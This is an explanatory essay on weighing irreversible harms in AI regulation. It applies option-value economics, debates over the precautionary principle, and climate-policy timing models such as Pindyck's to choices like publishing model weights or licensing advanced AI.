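# Irreversible choices in AI: weighing the permanent effects of regulating against those of waiting

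## What makes a decision irreversible?

A change is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only with great effort or expense, or after a long time. The idea comes mostly from environmental law and economics, where the standard cases are felled forests, extinct species and a warming atmosphere. A government deciding whether to restrain artificial intelligence can make lasting mistakes either way. It can allow the spread of systems that nobody can later recall, or it can adopt rules that stay in force after the reasons for them have gone and cause the country to lose capabilities it cannot easily regain.

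Two decisions can both be called "irreversible" but be hard to reverse in quite different ways. Suppose a company publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers it acquired in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. If the company regrets this a month later, it can take down its download page and ask other websites to do the same, but fully reversing the release would mean finding and deleting every copy on every private disk, and nobody has a list of those disks. Now suppose a legislature creates an agency that must license advanced AI models before they are released. The legislature can close the agency by repealing the statute, but that would not return the years in which firms shelved products while they waited for a license. By then, some license holders may also want to keep the agency because it keeps out their competitors.

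### Three usable meanings

Laws and treaties use the word "irreversible" freely, and *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) collects examples. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This is one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm does not excuse delay. American law requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in the projects they propose.

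Sunstein complains that irreversibility remains poorly defined and that its literal sense is no help at all. Time runs one way, so every act is literally irreversible. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Delay is irreversible too. If a government holds up an Alaskan oil project for five years, the oil is missing for those five years whatever happens later. By this standard, publishing a model's weights and keeping them private are both irreversible, so the standard doesn't help a government choose between them. Whether an act counts as irreversible also depends largely on how people describe it. A state that builds a highway in May can never change the fact that it did so, but it can still tear up the road in June.

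Sunstein considers three narrower meanings. In the simplest, a decision is irreversible if it causes a serious change for the worse that is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to undo. Permanence matters here only because it makes a harm worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Sunstein accepts this meaning but doesn't find it especially distinctive, since it mostly repeats that worse harms deserve more precaution.

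Economists define irreversibility more technically, in terms of sunk costs, which are spending or losses that people cannot recover if they later reverse the decision. A firm can take money back out of a bank account, but it cannot recover what it spent on advertising, and if it buys office computers and then sells them, it gets back only part of the price. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) makes the same distinction between running a factory and building one. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month at little loss, but one who builds too large a plant is stuck with it. Sunk costs can therefore be quite ordinary, such as the money an AI developer spends on a system to satisfy a licensing agency, if the system has no other use.

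The remaining meaning, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique. Sunstein argues that when people mourn a species of tiger, they mean that nothing else is the same kind of thing, not only that compensation would be expensive. Recording the loss as a sum of money therefore misdescribes it, even though the tiger is not infinitely valuable and people often trade unique goods for ordinary ones. Sunstein's later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), adds an awkward case in which something can be done to repair a loss, but outsiders may never know whether it was enough.

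Published weights are hard to recall because they are easy to copy, which also makes them nearly the opposite of unique. If AI policy threatens anything irreplaceable, human know-how is a better candidate. Fisher and Krutilla made a related point about dying arts and crafts. A species can survive the death of one animal if others can still breed, and a society can replace a lost machine if it still knows how to build one. The loss is grave when it takes the last breeding pair, or the last of the knowledge needed to start again.

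Neil Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asked whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. The same question is worth asking when someone calls an AI policy irreversible, because they may move from "hard to undo" to "bad" without giving an argument.

### Option value

Whoever makes an irreversible choice gives up not only the money sunk in it but also the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value." The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein retells their example, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how the costs and benefits will turn out. If they preserve the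 forest now, they can still log it in ten years, but they cannot undo logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of logging "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails."

The model behind this is short. In the version by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, there are two periods, and a planner decides in each whether to develop a piece of land. Development in the first period locks in development in the second. At the start of the second period the planner learns what the land is really worth in each use. Write P for the second-period benefit of preserving the land and D for the benefit of developing it, and let E stand for the expected value, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Option value is then

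E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The left-hand term is the average result for a planner who waits, learns, and then picks the better use. The right-hand term is the result for a planner who, before learning anything, picks the use that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because the planner who learns can always make the same choice as the one who doesn't. This doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about averages should accept some loss in order to wait.

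The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the same idea under another name, using a forest that officials can preserve or convert to farmland. If the forest turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic information, preserving it throughout is worth 320. If it does not, preserving it is worth 60. Waiting one period and then converting it is worth 140 in either case. Suppose for simplicity that the two outcomes are equally likely and that converting the forest at once is worth 200. Officials who must decide today will convert it, because preserving it is worth only 190 on average. Officials who can wait to learn what the forest contains will preserve it if the news is good (320) and convert it if the news is bad (140), for an average of 230. That is 30 more than converting at once, so they will wait.

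Fisher's formula gives 40 in this example because it measures the value of the information to officials who have already decided to wait. By waiting, they gave up 10, the difference between the 200 they passed up and the 190 they could expect from preservation without learning anything. The remaining 30 is the value of being able to postpone the decision. Fisher presented his measure as formally equivalent to the option value in the theory of business investment, where a firm can build a factory now or wait to see how prices change. The OECD chapter, citing later work by the economist Traeger, treats the two as distinct but related, which seems right because they differ here, at 40 and 30.

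Anthony Fisher later generalized the redwood argument into three conditions, which Sunstein quotes: the future costs and benefits of the alternatives are uncertain, that uncertainty may shrink over time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. Where all three hold, the reversible alternatives deserve extra weight.

People who invoke option value tend to forget the condition about learning. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if time will not reduce the uncertainty. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, gives one other reason to wait, which is that the action may do more good later. It also warns that delay often reduces the benefits and sometimes loses the opportunity altogether. The condition about irreversibility requires at least one irreversible alternative, but Sunstein thinks there may well be irreversible losses on all sides,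 in which case the three conditions alone do not favor any side.

Economists have begun to apply this reasoning to AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) proposed a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether a system can be released to the public immediately or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot observe how risky developers expect their systems to be. The trial delays full release to preserve an option, in Arrow and Fisher's sense, to withdraw the system. Publishing the weights at the start of the trial would remove that option, because the system could no longer be withdrawn.

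The value of keeping an option open varies a great deal. The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing at once instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. The survey was small, and neither study concerned frontier AI models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), but the difference between the results is a reason not to assume that option value always determines the right choice.

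Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, and notes that a constitution restrains a country in a similar way. A government that expects future pressure from lobbyists, or doubts its own patience, may want an AI rule precisely because it will be hard to repeal.

### Degrees of irreversibility

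Decisions vary in how reversible they are, although the redwood model includes only two kinds, reversible and final. The OECD chapter notes that after farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest may still grow there, which may look much the same but have a different ecology. Fisher and Krutilla argued that option value matters even when restoration is possible, if it would take too much money or time. To judge how reversible a change is, it helps to ask how much undoing it would cost, how long that would take, who has the power to do it, and what would still be lost afterward.

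Cost is often the easiest of these to estimate. A budget office could work out in advance the cost of closing a licensing agency, but not of recalling published weights, because the search for copies could go on indefinitely.

How long a change must last to count as irreversible depends on the subject. Fisher and Krutilla observed that a cleared tropical forest might superficially resemble the original within several generations, while damaged land in the arctic or high mountains would take centuries to recover, if it ever did. A three-year setback would matter little in forestry, but in AI it could span several generations of models.

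The two opening examples differ most in whether the decision-maker has the power to reverse the decision. A legislature can repeal its own statute, but a developer cannot delete a stranger's files. Even so, having the legal power to reverse a decision doesn't guarantee that officials will use it, and they mostly do not stop projects that are nearly finished. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, the American judge Stephen Breyer wrote of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built", and held that courts should consider this when deciding whether to halt a project that an agency has started without studying its environmental effects.

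Finally, reversing a decision does not always restore what was lost. Fisher and Krutilla described a dam that a government comes to regret. Engineers can dismantle it, but years of sediment have settled behind it and the banks may have slid into the water, so the valley will not be the same as before. Similarly, repealing an AI rule would not make up for the research that went undone while it was in force.

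Fisher and Krutilla also discussed a case that looks much like the opening pair. Yellowstone's geysers can be a national park or a source of geothermal power. A later legislature can repeal a law that protects them, but if power companies draw off the hot water, the underground pressure falls, the eruptions stop, and no engineer can restart them. In this comparison, published weights correspond to the drained geysers and the licensing agency to the park. The case for the park also assumes that society can get its electricity elsewhere and so gives up little by waiting. Whether an AI rule holds back anything so easy to replace is an open question.

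In AI policy, the four questions apply to at least five possible losses, three of which need defining. A rule is entrenched when people, money and institutions have adapted to it so much that it has become hard to change. A capability lead is the time a rival would need to match what the leading firm or country can do now. Oversight capacity is the staff, skills, access, legal powers and equipment that a state needs to examine AI systems and enforce rules.

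| What may be lost | How it could happen | Who would have to act to get it back | What might stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over deployed systems | Organizations rebuild their work around an AI system | The operator, and everyone who relies on the system | Skills that people let lapse |
| Control over published weights | A developer posts a model for download | Every holder of a copy | Any means of knowing that all copies are gone |
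| Freedom from an entrenched rule | Firms and officials adapt to the rule | The legislature, against those who gain from the rule | Products and research forgone |
| A capability lead | One country slows its developers while rivals carry on | Developers, with enough money, chips and staff | Whatever rivals gained in the meantime |
| Oversight capacity | A state dismisses its experts, or never hires any | The government, in competition with private employers | Experience, and working relations with AI firms |

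## Can acting and waiting both be irreversible?

Cass Sunstein argues that acting and waiting can both be irreversible, so a rule against irreversible harm cannot by itself settle whether a government should act. Someone still has to estimate the losses on each side. Sunstein first rejected a strong version of the precautionary principle, then proposed a narrower one, and later found that the narrower one could have a milder form of the same problem.

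### From the strong principle to a narrower one

The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is mild. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stricter. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, puts the burden of proof on the activity's supporters, and does not mention what the precautions may cost.

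In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that anyone who applied such a principle consistently could do nothing. A regulator who demands years of testing for new medicines protects some patients from dangerous drugs, but denies others a drug that would have saved them. Slow and fast approval both threaten health, so the principle forbids both. Similarly, genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but restricting them might lead to deaths where food is short. Sunstein thought people miss this because they focus on the risks of one option and barely notice those of the other.

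Sunstein's 2008 essay on irreversible harm defends a more modest rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It applies when regulators face a loss that they could not undo and do not know when it will come, how large it will be or how likely it is. They should then accept an extra burden, an "irreversibility premium", to keep their options open. The premium can be money or something else, such as a delay. The reasoning is that of option value: an investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine so that she has the option to mine it if mining gets cheaper. Sunstein offers no formula for the right premium, which he says depends on the details.

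This rule is clear when one side's losses are permanent and the other's are recoverable, but it is harder to apply when both are permanent.

### Posner's option and the money sunk in it

Sunstein reports that the American judge Richard Posner argued for early action on climate change, even though he accepted that experts disputed the size of the threat, which is a reason to wait for better information. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and some stay there for centuries, so their concentration can keep rising even while annual emissions fall. Posner therefore described modest emissions cuts now as "purchasing an option" to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. The cuts might lower that cost directly, by keeping gas out of the air, or indirectly, by pushing firms to invent cheaper ways of reducing pollution. He thought the same reasoning applied to other catastrophic risks,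 including those of genetically modified crops. Economists call the lasting harm that early action avoids a "sunk benefit", because later action could not recover it.

Sunstein considers this correct and important, but incomplete. Cutting emissions requires capital that nobody can get back. If a power company replaces a coal plant and scientists then find that warming is milder than they feared, the company still has the new plant and has lost the old one. The replacement may also be nuclear, with lasting dangers of its own. Governments that cut emissions therefore accept some irreversible losses to avoid others. In Sunstein's words, they are dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Anthony Fisher, who had set out the three conditions for option value, admitted that in the abstract the conditions do not show whether to spend on emission control sooner or later. Some economists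 even concluded that the conditions favor spending less.

For Sunstein, the answer depends on how large and how likely the losses are on each side. He favored greater worldwide investment in emission cuts. He wrote that "wait and learn" makes sense only if the world loses very little by delaying that investment, which he found increasingly implausible for climate change. Citing his argument as a general case for waiting would therefore misuse it. A critic of AI regulation can fairly object that compliance costs are sunk, but still has to weigh them against the losses from waiting.

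Sunstein also took the better arguments for delay seriously. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked why today's relatively poor generation should pay for the problems of later ones, which will almost certainly be richer and know more. Money spent on precautions now may also leave later generations with less to spend on repairs. Sunstein replied that waiting reduces what those generations will be able to do, perhaps severely. He added that the people who pay to keep an option open may be those who can least afford it. Strict climate rules would protect poor countries in particular, but countries such as India and China might still be better off if others let them keep emitting.

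### Are the two sides equally risky?

Some environmentalists think this line of argument creates a false balance. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post written during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, accuses opponents of precaution of talking as though every choice had equivalent risks on both sides. It argues that offshore drilling can permanently ruin a fishery, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. The newspaper had attacked a version of the precautionary principle that requires governments to prevent any risk at any cost, and the post rejects that version too, as "just a dumb principle that no one would argue for".

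The point about unequal risks is right, and Sunstein's own conclusion on climate change depends on it. But it is a factual claim that needs evidence in each case. The Center for Progressive Reform grants that if the alternative to drilling is more nuclear power, there are serious risks on both sides. Energy saving is a convenient example because it costs so little, but people disagree about whether restraining AI is anything like it.

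The claim that nobody holds the strong principle is harder to accept. Besides the Wingspread Statement, there is a bill in the Hawaii legislature, quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, that would have the state "adhere to the precautionary principle" on AI. It describes the principle as requiring would-be innovators to show that their innovation does no harm. The developer of a general-purpose model could probably never show that.

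American courts have faced cases with irreversible harm on both sides. For years, Sunstein notes, some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and readily ordered projects to stop, except where stopping would itself do irreparable damage. An order closing a logging road, for instance, might keep foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, but added that where environmental injury is likely, the balance will usually favor protecting the environment.

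### Is the principle incoherent?

Critics who call the precautionary principle incoherent may mean either of two things. Sunstein argues that the strong version forbids every option, including whatever it recommends. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that a precautionary decision rule conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies to Peterson's objection but does not address Sunstein's.

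Peterson divided outcomes into fatal and nonfatal. His version of the principle says, roughly, that if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, the decision-maker should choose the other. It ignores negligible chances. He then added three requirements:

- The decision-maker can rank all the acts consistently.
- The decision-maker never prefers an act to one whose outcomes are at least as good in every possible situation.
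- If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Peterson proved that his version of the principle and these requirements cannot all hold, and concluded that the principle had to go.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its assumptions. The compensation requirement assumes that people can trade ordinary benefits against catastrophes. Believers in the principle deny this, so the contradiction is no surprise. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker can list every possible outcome. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can do so, as when manufacturers began using the chemicals that later turned out to destroy ozone.

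His other objection is that Peterson's rule takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. To use invented numbers, suppose one method kills the repair crew in six situations, each with a 5% chance, and the other kills them in a single situation with a 20% chance. Under Peterson's rule, we compare 5% with 20% and choose the first method, which is fatal 30% of the time. No sensible advocate of precaution would accept that, so the theorem refutes a rule they don't need to defend. Boyer-Kassem adds that he has not shown the principle to be coherent, and only conjectures that a better version would be.

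Sunstein's complaint needs a different answer, which the philosopher Daniel Steel gave in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel asks that precautions be proportional, which partly means that a version of the principle must not recommend a measure it would also forbid. Someone who wants to restrict an activity because a plausible mechanism links it to catastrophe must therefore check whether an equally plausible mechanism links the restriction to catastrophe. If none does, the restriction stands, and among the measures that pass this test, the cheaper ones are better. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, limits the principle further, to systemic harms that could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction.

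Both accounts avoid paralysis because the side effects of most regulation fall well short of catastrophe. For AI, they avoid it only if the losses from restraint also fall short of catastrophe. Someone who believes that slowing AI would give a hostile state lasting military dominance, or leave humanity unable to stop a terrible pandemic, sees possible catastrophes on both sides. For that person, the principle leads to paralysis again, and the argument has to be about how plausible each catastrophe is.

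### Losses that differ in kind

Calling both a lost investment and a lost species irreversible can make them look as if they cancel out. The Center for Progressive Reform objects to this sort of comparison. It calls it nonsensical to ask how the possibility that people might never again fish for oysters in the Gulf compares with billions of dollars in profits. Boyer-Kassem has a related worry about fairness, and doubts that a decision framework should assume that an economic gain in one place can balance deaths in another.

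Sunstein holds that the difference in kind doesn't excuse anyone from choosing. A government that refuses to put a price on a species still does so implicitly when it decides how much to spend on saving it. Precautions can also destroy things that money cannot replace, so the objection doesn't automatically favor caution. But it does rule out treating all irreversible losses as equally large. A software firm's wasted spending on compliance is irreversible in the economist's sense, yet the firm may recover within a year. A rule could also delay an AI system that would have found a cure, and waiting to regulate could allow a careless release that helps someone start an epidemic. The resulting deaths would be permanent and would matter far more than the sunk costs.

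### Two kinds of error in AI policy

Since 2013 a European industry group has promoted an "innovation principle" to set beside the precautionary one. It asks lawmakers to assess and address the effect of every proposal on innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both come out of a single calculation about mistakes. A regulator can restrict a harmless technology or permit a harmful one, and has only imperfect evidence about which it faces. Signal detection theory, a method for setting cutoffs when evidence is unreliable, gives the threshold for restricting it:

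threshold = (chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (extra cost of wrongly restricting ÷ extra cost of wrongly permitting).

The severity of an error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision. The regulator should divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the technology is harmful by the probability of seeing it if the technology is harmless, and restrict the technology if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose that, before considering the evidence, the technology is nine times as likely to be harmless as harmful. If the two errors are equally severe, the threshold is 9, and the regulator needs strong evidence of harm before restricting it. If wrongly permitting the technology is 90 times as severe as wrongly restricting it, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the regulator should restrict it unless the evidence points strongly toward safety.

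When the losses from wrongly restricting a technology and wrongly permitting it are very unequal, the regulator should act without waiting for more research. Kaivanto identifies the weak precautionary principle with restricting at once and the weak innovation principle with permitting at once. The regulator should wait and monitor in the wide range between these two cases. The strongest forms of both principles in effect treat one of these errors as infinitely bad, so no evidence could change the decision. The model also offers an explanation of polarization. If people stop trusting science to distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, even a small difference in expected losses pushes them to one extreme or the other, and groups that see the losses differently end up at opposite extremes.

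The calculation accounts for Sunstein's point about nuclear power, because it includes the hazards that a precaution creates among the losses from restricting. Kaivanto gives the example of chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes did no harm to ozone but added to global warming. The calculation includes option value only among the losses from wrongly permitting a harmful technology. That seems too one-sided, because a restriction that is hard to reverse also destroys options, and their value belongs among the losses from wrongly restricting.

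Kaivanto concedes that interest groups would fight over every number. The difficulty is worse for general-purpose AI models because nobody can list all their uses, or therefore estimate all the harm from either error. In AI policy, Kaivanto's model is probably more useful for checking what an argument has left out.

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, leaves out most of the harms of wrongly permitting a technology. It cites research suggesting that African countries that were slow to approve genetically modified crops lost thousands of lives to malnutrition. The ten harms it lists, from higher prices to a weaker position against China, all come from restricting AI. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the most extreme precautionary principle,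 which is a little harsh, since ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power and would allow targeted rules for AI where the potential harm is more than minor. But it advises governments to wait and fix specific problems if they occur, because it says the great majority of innovations pose "modest and not irreversible risks". Even if that is true of most innovations, it may not be true of AI.

On the other side, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, and extends the precautionary principle to dangerous technologies in general. The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a fuller case for precaution in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They do not want a ban, and they list many likely benefits of AI, from earlier diagnosis to better farming, but they treat restraint as easy to undo. They argue that if humanity decides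 it has been too careful, "speeding up will remain an option for future generations", and that governments could relax the rules temporarily if a pandemic or an asteroid threatened.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that rules might hold back innovation so much that relaxing them in an emergency would come too late. They answer that being slightly better prepared for uncertain threats can't justify having no rules. That is a convincing reply to someone who wants no rules, but it leaves open how strict the rules could be, or how long they could last, before the option of speeding up lost most of its value.

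## What happens when climate models include both kinds of irreversibility?

Economists have studied how much an option is worth, and how quickly delay destroys it, most closely for climate change. The long-lasting gases that worried Posner are a reason to act early, while the unrecoverable spending that Sunstein pointed to is a reason to wait. Neither effect is always larger, and a small change in one assumption can reverse which choice is better.

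Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, says that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both kinds of irreversibility. It compares adopting a policy with never adopting it and ignores the option of adopting it later. Ignoring a policy's sunk costs leads an analyst to recommend it too soon, while ignoring its sunk benefit (the lasting harm that early action avoids) leads to recommending it too late.

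### Pindyck's two-period model

In Pindyck's simplest model, which uses invented numbers, industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution decays each year. Each ton in the air costs society $20 a year. Society can end the emissions permanently by spending $2 billion that it cannot recover. It can do this now or wait ten years, when it will learn whether each ton will cost $10 or $30 a year from then on, two outcomes that are equally likely. The discount rate, which converts future sums into today's money, is 4% a year.

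A conventional analysis favors acting at once, because ending the emissions would avoid $2.5 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion. But waiting lets society find out whether the policy is worth its cost. Ending emissions in year ten is worth $3.75 billion if the harm turns out to be $30 a ton, and society goes ahead, but only $1.25 billion if the harm is $10 a ton, in which case society does not adopt the policy.

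Write K for the cost of the policy, r for the discount rate, d for the decay rate, T for the delay in years, Q for yearly emissions, h for the present harm per ton and L for the low future value of that harm. By adopting the policy now instead of waiting, society loses

K × (1 − ½e^(−rT)).

It pays K at once, whereas by waiting it would have had only an even chance of paying, and ten years later. In return it gains

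[Qh ÷ r(r + d)] × (1 − e^(−rT)) + ½ × [QL ÷ r(r + d)] × e^(−rT).

The first term is the harm from ten more years of emissions. The second is the harm from later emissions, which continue only if the harm proves low. Otherwise, society adopts the policy in year ten. With Pindyck's numbers, adopting the policy now loses $1.330 billion and gains $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. The table shows how this result changes with his assumptions.

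| Assumptions | Lost by adopting now ($ billion) | Gained by adopting now ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost in year ten | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act |
| Harm turns out to be $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Harm of $0 or $40, and decay at 1% a year | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait |

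Halving the decay rate strengthens the case for acting, partly because of lost options and partly because pollution that lasts longer does more harm. The added harm raises the value of ending emissions immediately from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. This is the simplest of Sunstein's meanings of irreversibility, in which permanence makes a bad thing worse. Pindyck notes that 2% is too high for greenhouse gases, for which a consensus estimate would be closer to 0.5%. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, his formula gives a gain of about $1.66 billion, which clearly favors acting.

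In the third row, society can adopt the policy now, drop it in year ten if the harm proves low, and get back a fraction f of the cost. The loss from adopting now falls to K × (1 − ½(1 + f)e^(−rT)). The gain also falls, because emissions resume if the harm is low, as they would have continued if society had waited. When f is 90%, the loss falls by more than the gain.

Once the policy is in place, keeping it avoids $1.25 billion of harm even in the low case, so society would reverse it only if it could recover more than that amount, which is 62.5% of the policy's cost. Acting now is the better choice only if society can recover about 75% of the cost.

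Pindyck also let society choose how far to cut emissions. In one example, the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate and each further ton costs more than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million. If the first ton costs $1,000 and costs rise at the same rate, acting now is better by $76 million, because there is less to regret in making the first cuts early when they cost less.

### The good news principle

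In the table's fourth row, Pindyck made the future more uncertain without changing the average harm. Although this makes the worst case worse, it also makes waiting much more attractive, even when the pollution decays slowly.

Pindyck calls this a "good news principle," meaning that the value of waiting depends on the regret society avoids if the harm proves small. If the harm proves large, society adopts the policy whether or not it waited. Waiting only adds ten years of pollution, and the expected cost of that pollution depends on the average harm, which has not changed. If the harm proves small, a society that waited has saved $2 billion, and the smaller the harm, the less it suffers from the emissions that continue.

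The principle depends on demanding assumptions. One is that the average stays fixed, so whenever the bad outcome gets worse, the good outcome gets better by the same amount. Suppose the bad outcome rises to $40 a ton while the good one stays at $10. In Pindyck's model, the gain from acting now is then about $1.40 billion, which is more than the $1.330 billion lost, so society should act. New evidence that the worst case is worse than people thought is usually like this, because it gives no reason to think the best case has improved.

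He also assumes that damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, and that the policy will work as well in year ten as it does today. If ten years of emissions could set off a collapse that no later policy could stop, the bad outcome would strongly affect when to adopt the policy. Anyone who cites the principle to argue for waiting should therefore show that people could still stop the harm later.

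In a second model, society can adopt the policy at any time and keeps receiving information. Pindyck assumed that the pollution never decays, which should help the case for acting. Even so, under his main assumptions society should act only when the expected benefits are more than twice the cost. This high threshold comes mostly from uncertainty about how much harm each ton does. Uncertainty about the amount of pollution matters much less once a lot has built up.

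Governments could start with a low carbon tax and adjust it every few years instead of making one large decision. Pindyck was skeptical, because policies are politically hard to adopt and hard to change once in place. He conceded, though, that treating them as completely irreversible may be extreme.

### Why lasting pollution may not justify lower emissions

Other economists asked whether the prospect of learning is itself a reason to emit less today. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, modeled two opposing effects when people learn about the damage over time. A planner might emit less to avoid irreversible damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting money on it. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, reports that the dominant effect in Kolstad's model depends on how fast the pollution decays, how fast the pollution-control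 equipment wears out, and what people expect the damage to be.

Kolstad then ran simulations over many periods, based on DICE, economist William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. Sunk equipment had a significant effect on early investment, but the irreversibility of emissions did not. Fisher explains that emissions are irreversible in these simulations because they cannot be negative, so nobody can take back what industry has already emitted. This limit matters only if bad news would make the planner want negative emissions. It never did in Kolstad's simulations, because a planner who had invested too little at first could make up for it by investing a bit more later.

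*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) studies the same problem mathematically. Several economists had argued that the chance of better information later is a reason to cut emissions more now, an idea that goes back to Arrow and Fisher's work on preserving land. In 1980, Larry Epstein had published general conditions for testing such claims. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies none of these conditions, so economists cannot use Epstein's analysis to determine whether the argument holds for the climate.

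Ulph and Ulph then showed that, in their two-period model, the prospect of learning lowers today's emissions if a planner who expected to learn nothing would already be constrained by the rule that emissions cannot fall below zero. This condition is hard to meet, though less so now that many governments are aiming for net zero emissions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) reports that in Ulph and Ulph's simulations over many periods, emissions were higher with learning than without it. This can happen because a planner who will never know more has to guard against the worst from the start, while one who expects to learn more can keep emitting and cut sharply if the news is bad.

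### Why Fisher and Narain's result changed

In a 1998 working paper, Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain found that the buildup of greenhouse gases affected the best policy more than sunk investment did. They found the opposite in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (2003), where sunk investment had the stronger effect.

The theory in the 1998 paper addresses a different question. It covers an unlimited future in which the only uncertainty is whether a catastrophe will strike and destroy all well-being forever. Nobody could act on news of the catastrophe, so there is no reason to wait for it, and sunk spending loses its main disadvantage. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, used nearly the same model to study the steady state, the level at which the economy eventually settles. People there invest only to replace worn-out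 equipment. They don't want to convert equipment to another use, so being unable to do so doesn't matter. Sunk capital therefore had no effect on long-run investment, while longer-lasting pollution increased it. Narain and Fisher recognized that for greenhouse gases the more pressing issue is how soon and how strictly to control emissions.

The 2003 paper models that decision over two periods. At the start of the second, the planner learns how much damage warming has done, if any, and can still respond. Fisher and Narain (2002), the working-paper version, reports a simulation based on DICE with ten-year periods. The best initial investment falls from about $30 billion to nothing as pollution-control equipment goes from fully convertible to completely sunk, but rises only from about $19 billion to $20 billion as greenhouse gases go from decaying rapidly to being permanent.

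Decay makes little difference within a ten-year period, so a model with two such periods leaves out most of what makes lasting gases a problem. Fisher's 2000 lecture cites a calculation in which carbon dioxide levels after a thousand years are still well over twice their level at the time. The two-period result therefore doesn't show that sunk costs matter 30 times as much as these gases. The long-run models leave out the learning that gives waiting its value, so both approaches treat poorly the effect that comes out weaker in their results.

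A model covering a longer period would not necessarily favor action either. Fisher pointed out that damage so far in the future matters only if the discount rate is low. At Pindyck's discount rate of 4%, a gas that never decays does only about an eighth more harm, in today's money, than one that decays at 0.5% a year.

The definition of "sunk" also matters. Kolstad treated equipment as sunk if it lasts a long time, and Fisher and Narain treated it as sunk if nobody can convert it to another use. When Fisher and Narain tried Kolstad's definition in their 2002 simulation, making equipment more sunk increased investment, because equipment that lasts longer is worth more. The disagreement is partly about which definition captures the real worry. For a government afraid of wasting money, it is surely Fisher and Narain's, since a durable machine commits the government to little if somebody else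 will buy it.

### Thresholds and sunk polluting capital

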